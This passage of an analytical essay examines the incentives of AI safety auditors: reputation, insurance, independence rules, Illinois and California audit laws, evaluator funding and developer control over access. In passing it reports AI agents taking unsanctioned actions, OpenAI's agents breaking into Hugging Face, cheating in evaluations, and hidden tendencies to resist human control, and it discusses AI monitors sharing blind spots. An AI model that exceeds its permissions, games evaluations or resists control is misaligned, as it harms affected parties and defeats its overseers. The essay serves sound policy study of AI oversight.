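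Scholl doubts that verifiers would risk losing clients by being strict. He notes that in Fathom's version, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, a verifier couldn't impose a meaningful penalty on a developer without cutting off its own income. Supporters can reply that a careless verifier would lose its licence, and with it the income from every client. That threat works only if the government is willing to revoke licences. Fathom told the Senate committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including Fathom, were qualified to certify AI under the original bill. Scholl argues that governments have deliberately kept large accounting firms in business because so few remain. He adds that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

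SB 813 as signed avoids the worst of this pressure because a certificate no longer brings immunity. But developers also have less reason to volunteer, so the state may have auditors with better incentives but fewer audits.

### Insurers want to know the truth

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if an audit is wrong in either direction. Suppose it covers claims of up to $100 million, 30% of models have a serious fault, and each faulty model has a 5% chance of causing a claim for the full amount. The expected cost is $5 million for a faulty model and nothing for a sound one. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge the average, $1.5 million. If it trusts a false clean report, it undercharges by up to $5 million. If it trusts a false alarm, it overcharges and may lose a good customer to a rival.

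Insurers therefore have a financial reason to fund better tests and re-checks, and Brundage and colleagues want them to help pay for independent assessments of audit quality. But an insurer may prefer to keep its findings private, since accurate information about risk gives it an advantage over competitors. Its funding would then help uncover more faults, but the public would not learn about them.

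An insurer's losses are also capped. If a missed fault causes $10 billion of harm, an insurer with a $100 million limit pays 1% of it, so it has much the same problem as the judgment-proof auditor. A higher limit would give it more reason to investigate catastrophic risks, but insurers may be unwilling to offer one. Some want to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them with no financial stake in whether an audit was right. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

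## What a wrong report costs an auditor's reputation

An auditor with few assets and no insurance may still have a valuable reputation. Clients pay for an outside report because other people believe it, and people may stop believing an auditor who is found to have missed problems. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) describes concern for reputation and the threat of lawsuits as the two main reasons auditors have to do good work.

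### From an exposed miss to lost income

A wrong report damages an auditor's reputation only if somebody discovers the fault that the auditor missed or hid and traces it to the report. Readers then trust the auditor's other reports less. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes a model in which a company's share price falls when investors learn that its auditor did a poor job for another client. The auditor's name is then worth less to its clients, so they leave or insist on a lower fee.

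A well-regarded auditor can survive a miss that would badly damage a newcomer, because readers trusted it more to begin with. Suppose careful auditors report 80% of serious faults and careless ones report 20%. If readers think a newcomer is equally likely to be careful or careless, one exposed miss lowers the chance that it is careful from 50% to 20%. If they were 99% sure that a well-regarded auditor was careful, the same miss lowers that chance only to 96%.

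The threat of a damaged reputation is weak if mistakes rarely surface, or surface after the auditor has collected years of fees. It also depends on what clients want. A client that has to convince sceptical investors needs an auditor they trust, but a client that only needs a signature may not care. According to *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), bond issuers often only needed the rating. Financial rules made some investors hold only bonds with good ratings, so a good rating was worth buying even if it was inaccurate. The main agencies stayed very powerful after the 2008 crisis ruined their reputations. The White House accord could have a similar effect on AI audits, since a developer can comply by hiring an auditor that nobody trusts.

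### Building a reputation and spending it

Rating agencies accused of inflating ratings before 2008 replied that they would never have risked their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence with a model. Investors in the model can't tell whether an agency is committed to honesty or is honest only while honesty is profitable. A complex product that gets a low rating never reaches the market, so the agency earns no fee from it. The fee for a high rating rises with the agency's reputation.

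Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, an agency without a commitment to honesty is sometimes too lax whatever its reputation, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency with a modest reputation can gain from honesty because a better reputation will let it charge more later. Once its reputation is about as good as it can get, more honesty adds little, and the agency can charge the most for a false rating.

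A simplified example with invented numbers shows why other income matters. Suppose an agency could earn $100 million a year by giving every product a high rating. Half of the complex products don't deserve one, so an honest agency gives up half of the fees from them. If a false rating were discovered, the agency would lose all its future income, which is worth five times what it earns in an honest year. If a year of inflated ratings has a 5% chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only when complex products bring in no more than 40% of the $100 million. If the chance is 10%, that limit rises to about 67%. If it is 20% or more, honesty is more profitable even for an agency that rates only complex products.

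Mathis and colleagues support their model with evidence that the three main agencies rated a rising share of subprime mortgage securities AAA over the eight years before they wrote. But honest mistakes could also have raised that share. Jeon and Lovo note that the rating model Fitch, one of the agencies, used in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and would have broken down if they fell by 2%.

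Other theorists are more optimistic. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation leads agencies to issue sound ratings even though issuers pay for them, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation changes with fee income and the chance of default. In a boom, an agency can earn more fees today, and fewer defaults expose its mistakes.

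Losing business can even make a rating agency more lenient. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that Standard & Poor's eased its standards compared with other agencies after a procedural mistake shut it out of a large part of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities. It then won back some of the business. The easing may not have caused the recovery, but the pattern would fit customers wanting high ratings more than accurate ones.

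For an AI auditor, the complex products are the most capable models, whose faults are hard to verify. A consulting firm such as Accenture has plenty of other income, which should make it more careful, but only if its other clients would leave over a missed fault in an AI model and the other income doesn't depend on the developer it audits. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, so some of its other income may depend on Anthropic.

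### Japan and Germany, where investors rarely sued

When an American auditor fails, its clients may leave because they no longer trust it or because lawsuits are draining the money that could have compensated investors. The effect of lost trust is easier to isolate in Japan, where investors hardly ever sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, audited the cosmetics company Kanebo, which revealed in 2004 that it had fraudulently overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. ChuoAoyama's auditors later admitted in court that they had taken part in the fraud. In May 2006, the Japanese regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audits for two months, although most people had expected a modest fine.

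Skinner and Srinivasan found that the number of ChuoAoyama's Tokyo-listed clients fell from 469 to 362 in the next fiscal year, even including 52 that moved to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up to do better audits. Almost 24% of ChuoAoyama's clients changed auditor, compared with about 1% in most years at the other large firms.

Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave ChuoAoyama, while companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were more likely to stay. This fits the idea that companies care about an auditor's reputation when they have to convince outsiders. Fear that the firm would collapse doesn't seem to explain the departures, since no clients left between the end of the suspension and December 2006, when another accounting scandal led PwC to close most of the business. Clients also didn't follow their old auditors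 to new firms. Japanese partners sign audit reports by name, and none of the companies that moved to a rival that year kept a partner who had signed before.

However, clients were slow to react to the damage to the firm's reputation, and it took action by the regulator to make them leave. ChuoAoyama had 471 of these clients in fiscal 2004 and still had 469 a year later, although prosecutors had searched its offices and indicted three of its auditors in between. Most of its partners came from a firm that had already been responsible for three failed audits. The suspension also made leaving easier, because companies had to look for a temporary auditor anyway. About two-thirds still returned afterward.

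The effect on clients' share prices is less clear. Skinner and Srinivasan found that shares in ChuoAoyama's clients returned only about 0.15% a day less than expected around 11 key events, a result barely distinguishable from chance. They warn that the news came out too gradually for its effect to be measured well. By contrast, *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found a significant fall. Clients have less reason to replace a discredited auditor if its loss of reputation barely lowers their share prices.

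In Germany, where the law shielded auditors from most shareholder claims, KPMG was similarly hurt by an accounting scandal at its client ComROAD. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's clients fell about 3% more than expected around the scandal's main events. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, mostly small companies that had recently gone public, as ComROAD had. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG might have dropped some of these clients itself because they were risky.

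Skinner and Srinivasan report that an earlier British study by Lennox found no such punishment, as clients generally kept their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994. Reputation evidently matters in some cases, but an ordinary missed fault probably harms an auditor's reputation less than the two scandals did, because those were large enough to attract researchers.

### The dispute over Arthur Andersen

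Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its entire American audit business in 2002. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss came from damage to its reputation.

Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied share prices after Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded many documents. Andersen's other clients lost about 2% of their value over three days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4%. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attribute the losses to a sharp fall in oil prices and to differences between the industries that Andersen and its rivals served. Houston is a centre of the oil industry, so the larger loss there could reflect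 either the fall in oil prices or damage to Andersen's reputation.

Most of Andersen's clients stayed until the firm was indicted. Knowledge at Wharton cites a newspaper count of 34 departures by 13 March 2002, the day before the indictment became public. Andersen had about 900 listed American clients even without counting financial firms, so fewer than 4% had left. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) similarly found that about 95% of the clients in its sample changed auditors only after the indictment. By then they had to consider whether Andersen would survive, so their departures are weak evidence of the effect of reputation alone.

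The order in which clients left Andersen is better evidence that reputation played some part. The University of Michigan's *Client defections* found that companies with strong institutional investors and many analysts tended to leave earlier. *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions* (Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan, 2007) found that clients' share prices rose when they switched auditors, and rose most for those that had lost most from the Enron revelations. Investors also seem to have cared about independence. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* found that news of the indictment hurt clients' share prices more when the market doubted Andersen's independence from them.

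The collapse of a firm may hurt its staff much less than its owners. Many of Andersen's clients followed their audit teams to new firms. When PwC closed what was left of ChuoAoyama in 2007, between about a quarter and half of the clients at each new firm still had a partner who had signed their audit reports before. An employee who expects to move to a rival with the same clients has less to fear from a wrong report.

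### Which AI faults would damage an auditor's name

People discover some AI faults quickly. Users may find within weeks that a model's safeguards are easy to get around, and the victims of a hacking agent may notice the attack. AISI discovered its own agents' unsanctioned actions within three days. An auditor that had just declared a model safe would have trouble explaining why it missed a fault like these. A hidden tendency to resist human control might not show for years, if ever, and if it did, the auditor could blame later changes to the model.

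Reputation therefore gives an auditor more reason to look for faults that are likely to surface soon than for faults that could do the most harm. Suppose a model has one fault with a 60% chance of surfacing within a year and another with a 1% chance, and missing a fault that later surfaces would cost the auditor $10 million of future income. A test that raises the chance of detecting the first fault by 10 percentage points is worth $600,000 to the auditor. A test that does the same for the second fault is worth $10,000, even if that fault could cause a catastrophe.

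An auditor has few clients to lose because there are so few frontier developers, and those developers have few qualified auditors to choose from. When the Japanese regulator suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama, it admitted that some companies might not find a temporary replacement. If only a handful of evaluators can test a frontier model, a developer or government may keep using an evaluator after it has issued a wrong report.

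### Whose good opinion a donor-funded evaluator needs

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need developers' fees, but it still needs a good reputation with several groups that want different things. Donors who give because they fear AI catastrophes may be more impressed by a worrying discovery than by a clean result. A false alarm is also less likely to hurt the evaluator's reputation than a mistaken clean report. If a developer adds safeguards after a warning, nobody learns whether the model would otherwise have caused harm, whereas a public disaster can expose a mistaken clean report.

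Developers create the opposite incentive because they control access to unreleased models, and an evaluator without access can't do much of the work its donors pay for. Other researchers are more likely to reward accuracy because they can try to reproduce results and criticise methods, as Witkin did with METR's sample and tasks. But they can check only what the evaluator publishes, and the most important evidence in an audit is often confidential.

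These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. Donors may care mostly about the danger of AI in general, while developers care about what an evaluator writes about their models. An evaluator could please both by publishing alarming general research and lenient reports on particular models. Nobody seems to have tested whether evaluators do this. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't obviously favour either side, since it gave a wide range of estimates and called none of them robust.

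An evaluator that wants to look accurate may also hide what it found. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Beatriz Mariano in which a rating agency unsure of its own information issues whichever rating is most likely to prove right. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous fault, and a test flags 80% of those models but also 10% of sound ones. A flagged model has a 30% chance of having the fault. An evaluator that wants to be right as often as possible would call it safe, even though the fault is six times as likely as readers believed before the test. The evaluator could publish the 30% figure instead of a verdict, but readers would need to compare many such figures with the eventual outcomes to judge how good the evaluator was.

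New evaluators may be under the most pressure. In Jeon and Lovo's model, a patient agency with an established position can issue truthful ratings and wait for the public to learn how good its information is. An entrant that must reach a certain reputation by a deadline can't credibly promise to do the same, and its ratings only loosely reflect what it knows. A new evaluator with one year of funding is in a similar position if it has to impress donors before the money runs out.

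### When more funding gives an auditor more to lose

Extra funding can make an auditor more careful, because a larger organisation has more future income to lose. This only works if donors would stop giving after the auditor was publicly shown to have missed a problem. METR's $71 million of commitments should make it less afraid of offending a developer, since that money doesn't come from developers' fees. But to the extent that donors can't withdraw those commitments, METR's only financial reason to protect its reputation is the prospect of the next grant.

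It also matters how the income is divided. In DeAngelo's account, an auditor with enough equally valuable clients stays honest because an exposed cover-up would cost it all of them. If some payers matter more than others, the auditor reports a fault when

q ≥ s

where q is the chance that a cover-up comes to light and s is the share of the auditor's income that comes from the offended payer. The total doesn't appear in the condition, so doubling every payer's contribution changes nothing.

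An auditor that gets $15 million of its $20 million a year from a single payer will report a fault that the payer dislikes only if the chance of a wrong report being exposed is at least 75%. Another $20 million from the same payer raises this threshold to about 88%, while $20 million from new, independent donors lowers it to about 38%.

The payer could be a developer that wants a fault kept quiet or a donor that wants a warning. With such a donor, the auditor is tempted to exaggerate, and q is the chance that somebody proves the alarm false. A developer that has never paid an evaluator can have the same influence as a payer if it controls the evaluator's access. If the evaluator's donors would stop funding it once the developer denied it access, the developer effectively controls those donations.

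## Rules on auditor independence

A developer can influence an auditor through fees, consulting contracts, access to its models or the prospect of a job. Independence rules ban or limit these ties so that auditors will report more of what they find (r). But most of these rules also shrink the pool of people who may do the audit, which can lower the chance of finding faults (d).

### What each rule removes

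The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because an auditor may keep quiet to protect a consulting contract. The auditor in the earlier example has $5 million of other exposure and a 50% chance that a cover-up comes to light, so it reports a fault if doing so would cost it no more than $5 million of future income. If a developer's audits are worth $1 million to it and consulting is worth $10 million, it hides the fault. If the law forbids the consulting, reporting would cost it only the $1 million from audits, so it reports the fault.

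If a rule barred auditors from consulting for their clients, the developer could still pay the same $10 million through a generous audit fee. The rule also would not cover some ties, such as Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools. And it would exclude consultants who know where a company's monitoring system is weak because they helped build it, although they would be judging their own work if they audited it.

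Investors seem to care about such ties, judging by the share prices of Arthur Andersen's clients, but their reaction doesn't prove that the ties made the audits less accurate.

Some countries make companies change auditors after a set number of years, which limits how much future income one client can threaten to withdraw. If a client is worth $1 million a year, the auditor in the example hides a fault when it expects to keep the client for eight more years and reports the fault when it expects five or fewer. With a six-year limit, it would report a fault even after its first audit, because at most five years would remain.

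Gujarat's old rules already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, yet false reports were common. Hardly anyone checked the readings, and an auditor who lost one plant could win others with a reputation for leniency. Limiting the income from one client doesn't help much if every other client also wants a lenient report.

A new auditor also has to learn how the company works. Suppose an auditor finds 45% of faults in its first year with a developer and 60% in later years. Changing auditors every three years lowers the average to 55%. If auditors would otherwise report 70% of what they find, changing them improves audit quality only if it raises that share to more than 76%. The loss may be smaller in tests of models, since developers replace models so often that much of an auditor's knowledge goes out of date anyway. It is probably larger in reviews of a company's governance,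 which changes more slowly.

Another rule caps the share of income an auditor may get from one client. Under a 15% cap, the earlier condition q ≥ s means that the auditor stays honest if at least 15% of cover-ups come to light. But an auditor serving only the six companies that signed the White House accord couldn't comply, because at least one would provide at least a sixth of its income. A specialist with a $1 million contract would need total income of about $6.7 million. The cap would therefore favour large consulting firms, for which an AI audit is a small job, over small groups that do little else.

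Waiting periods address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors hope to work for the company they audit. An extreme example of this conflict is the PCAOB employee who passed inspection plans to KPMG while seeking a job there. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, since someone who has just left a developer may be asked to judge their former team's work.

Researchers will want compensation for having to wait before they can join a developer. Suppose an evaluator's staff typically leave for a developer after three years, and a compulsory one-year wait would cost each of them $600,000 in pay. To make up for it, the evaluator would have to offer each of them about $200,000 more a year, which is 40% of the highest salary METR advertises.

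### Auditors who believe their own lenient reports

All four rules treat leniency as a choice. But if Bazerman and others are right about unconscious bias, an auditor close to a client may sincerely conclude that an unwelcome finding is trivial.

A penalty for lying doesn't affect that auditor. If it sincerely dismisses 30% of the serious faults it finds, r can't rise above 70%, however large the penalty for concealment. A penalty for negligence might help a little by giving the auditor a reason to ask for a second opinion.

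AI evaluations leave a lot of room for this kind of error. METR published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because it wasn't clear how to score cheating. An evaluator that had to choose one could have honestly defended any of them. If an auditor decides how to score doubtful runs before it sees any results, it has less room to favour the developer. A second reviewer who doesn't know which company built the model could rate how serious each finding is. Choosing the auditor at random, as in Gujarat, removes part of the relationship that causes the bias, though an auditor paid by a developer may still come to share the developer's point of view.

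Disclosure doesn't remove the bias either. A reader who learns that an auditor has worked for the developer knows to be careful, but can't tell how much bias to correct for.

### The rules that AI auditors face

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations (requirement 2.3), according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, meets this requirement partly by barring anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer's systems. Outsiders can hold an evaluator to a published policy, but the standard applies only to evaluators that choose to adopt it.

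Illinois has gone much further. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act's definitions don't cover the term, so it's unclear whether a consulting contract or an auditor's employee owning shares in the developer would qualify. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report and explain how it manages them.

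The developer cannot make any payment depend on the audit's results. This prevents it from rewarding a clean report, but also from paying a bounty for each fault. A fee that the auditor forfeits if a re-check finds a fault the auditor missed might still be legal, since it would depend on the re-check. Without such a fee, auditors will effectively get a flat fee, and in the model of the auditor's effort, a flat fee gives them no reason to test harder.

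The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, not whether its model is safe. The requirements include publishing a plan for catastrophic risks and following it, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

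The auditor writes and signs the report, but the developer may remove information before publication to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, and must publish a summary and the redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the same redactions apply to the access they can demand. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing state bills in 2025, another Illinois bill, HB 3506, which was rejected, would have made an unredacted copy available to the attorney general.

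Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. An attorney general who can see only the redacted report will also struggle to tell whether the developer removed something it shouldn't have.

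California's AB 1405, a measure on the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version, which would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and describe their methods before doing certain audits from 2027. The agency would keep any reports submitted about an auditor for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled, plus 10 years, and share them with other agencies for enforcement. That could make an auditor's past failures easier to trace.

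LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version of the bill that also covered whether the audited company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. That version included rules on confidential information and protection for whistleblowers.

The registry may cover few audits of the most capable models at first. The pre-enactment text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* applies the registry's rules to audits that a state law requires. California dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and audits under SB 813 are voluntary.

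The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. As *AI Audits* explains, developers who follow the Code should include the results of independent outside evaluations in a report on each model, or explain why they have none. The evaluators should be qualified and have suitable access and resources, and the developer should not interfere. The EU's AI Office can use the report to judge whether the developer complies with the Act.

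Developers under the Code still choose their own evaluators, as they do in Illinois. None of these rules has a regulator choose the auditor or assigns auditors at random. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. They would let a company correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

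### Grading independence by its weakest link

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. The scheme is for audits of AI agents, in which another AI system often does much of the checking.

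| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Systems the auditor uses | Evidence it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and tools as the audited agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that an outside witness can verify |
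| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records produced in protected hardware that proves which code ran |

An Illinois audit couldn't score above 2, because the developer appoints and pays the auditor. It would score 0 if the auditor used only the developer's model to search for faults, since the auditor and developer would then tend to miss the same ones.

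Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the audited agent missed. They multiply the chance of catching the fault, which depends on the auditor's systems, by the chance of reporting it, which depends on who controls the auditor. Their formula is DeAngelo's d × r, except that the result is zero if the fault left no trustworthy record. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them.

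The worst result across four types of fault varies widely with the arrangement.

| Audit | Grades (control, systems, evidence) | Lowest grade | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the developer's model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different systems | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with moderately different systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm with very different systems | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
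| Regulator's auditor relying on provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor with the best systems and evidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

On these figures, a company that replaced its internal team with an outside firm could get a much worse audit if the firm used the company's own model. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind the figures rather than taking them from real audits. If different systems are assumed to help less, the internal team's result falls from 51.6% to 30.6%. The figures also leave out false alarms and whatever human auditors find by their own testing.

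The table also shows a flaw in the grading. The internal team with different systems gets a lower grade than the outside firm with moderately different ones, but does better. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this flaw and want auditors to publish all three grades. They still use the lowest grade as the summary because an average would hide a fatal weakness. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the worst result 92% of the time, while the lowest grade overstated it 27% of the time.

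Their argument also limits what extra money can buy. If n AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, with correlation ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent opinions, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth no more than about 2.3. Judging text isn't the same as auditing, so the figure may not carry over. But an auditor whose AI reviewers share blind spots would do better to pay for a different kind of check than for more of the same.

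### When strict rules cost detection

Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. A rule that excludes them improves Q only if r rises by a larger proportion than d falls. For example, if the rule raises r from 70% to 90%, d can fall from 60% to about 47% before Q gets worse.

More money can change the answer. Suppose the auditors who remain eligible need twice as much money to reach the same detection rate. An auditor that spends its whole budget on testing would get the following results under the invented detection curve used earlier.

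| Budget ($ millions) | Q without the rule | Q with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 58% | 58% |
| 4 | 62% | 70% |

On a small budget, the rule lowers audit quality. A funder who had been spending $1 million would need about $1.35 million to get the same quality under the rule. Above about $2.5 million, the rule raises quality, because further testing finds few new faults and the auditor gains more from reporting what it has already found. If the rule raised r only to 77%, the budget would have to exceed about $4.6 million for the rule to improve quality. Independence rules and funding can therefore work better together than either does alone.

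This assumes that less experienced people can find the same faults if they have more time and computing power, but some faults may take skills they lack. If the rule also lowered the highest possible detection rate from 90% to 60%, Q could never exceed 54% with the rule, compared with 63% without it. More funding could not make up the difference until more people had learned to do the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued against it, calling its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The Center replies that audits don't begin until 2028 and that the law will encourage people to enter the field. But METR has had difficulty hiring researchers despite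 having plenty of money, which suggests that the new auditors may arrive slowly.

Narrower rules would exclude fewer people. Someone who owns shares in one developer could still audit the other five that signed the accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could form consortia or hire subcontractors. A specialist with ties to the developer might help design the tests, while people without ties ran them and decided what to report. The specialist could still steer the tests away from a fault that would embarrass the developer, so a second specialist would have to review the design.

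### Measuring the gain and the loss

To test whether a rule does more good than harm, a researcher could plant known faults in copies of a model and randomly assign each copy to auditors with or without ties to the developer. The auditors' notes would show which faults they found, and their reports would show which of those they disclosed. Detecting a rise in the disclosure rate r from 70% to 90%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 59 found faults in each group. If auditors with ties found 57% of faults and the others found 35%, the researcher would have to plant about 100 faults for the first group and 170 for the second. The real numbers would be higher because faults in the same audit aren't independent, as an auditor who hides one may well hide them all.

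The auditors would also have to believe that they could lose future work by writing an unwelcome report. If they knew they were in an experiment, they would have no reason to hide anything, and r would look high in both groups.

Having second teams re-check real audits avoids that problem. If stricter rules work, these teams should find fewer faults that auditors noted but left out of their reports. If the rules exclude too many skilled auditors, the teams should find more faults that the auditors never noticed. The teams would need the auditors' notes and full reports to tell the two kinds of fault apart. The Illinois law lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read sensitive material on site, so some of the records needed to test its independence rules may never exist.

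## Who pays AI safety evaluators now, and the proposed alternatives

Most independence rules deal with fees, shares and jobs. The best-known AI evaluators take little or no money from developers, but they can't do much of their work unless developers give them access.

### Where evaluators get their money

METR gets most of its income from donors, including foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. AISI would be a natural choice to re-check METR's work, but it would be checking an organisation it funds.

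METR names many of its donors, but outsiders can't see all of its ties. Its policy *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality and covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI labs.

Transluce has looser rules. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies. Suppose every Anthropic donor would stop giving after an unwelcome report, and Transluce would lose all its income if it were caught hiding a fault. It would have a financial reason to report a fault in an Anthropic model only if the chance of being caught was at least 32%.

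That is probably too pessimistic, because these donors are individuals and many of them may want Transluce to find faults. But if much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, a damaging report could leave them with less to donate, even if none of them wanted to punish Transluce. The donations could also tempt an evaluator to be hard on Anthropic's rivals. Transluce's policy is to disclose, when it publishes an evaluation, any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. The policy also allows Transluce to charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but by November 2026 it had never done so.

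OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), so the payment counts as a flat fee in the model of the auditor's effort. One assessor is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as hired by OpenAI but does not report a fee.

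Anthropic pays directly for the Accenture evaluators who work inside the company. It justified this by citing the importance and urgency of the work, and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). CNBC also reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors have reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, but they presumably also want it to win clients.

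A developer can also offer to buy its evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, sells tools for studying what happens inside AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A 1% chance of such a sale would be worth $50 million to an evaluator's owners, about six times what METR spent in 2024. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't seeking a sale, but a rule that covered only audit fees would not address this incentive.

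AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies, so their budgets don't depend on developers. They still rely on developers for access, because their agreements with OpenAI are voluntary.

### Dependence without fees

METR gets free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This gives the companies fairly little leverage over METR, which has $71 million in funding commitments and could pay for its own tokens. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

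In return for access, developers have often demanded control over publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. "Confidential information" covered the assessor's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor might have needed permission to disclose the approval requirement. One excerpt lifted confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

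OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to make sure they are accurate. Both are legitimate aims, and a review can remove honest mistakes. But the developer also has the most to gain from deciding that an embarrassing finding is inaccurate.

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outside researchers, including METR staff, to investigate. METR took no payment. The researchers first had two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers,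 Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The team needed more people and more days, since more money for computing would have bought more of that same output.

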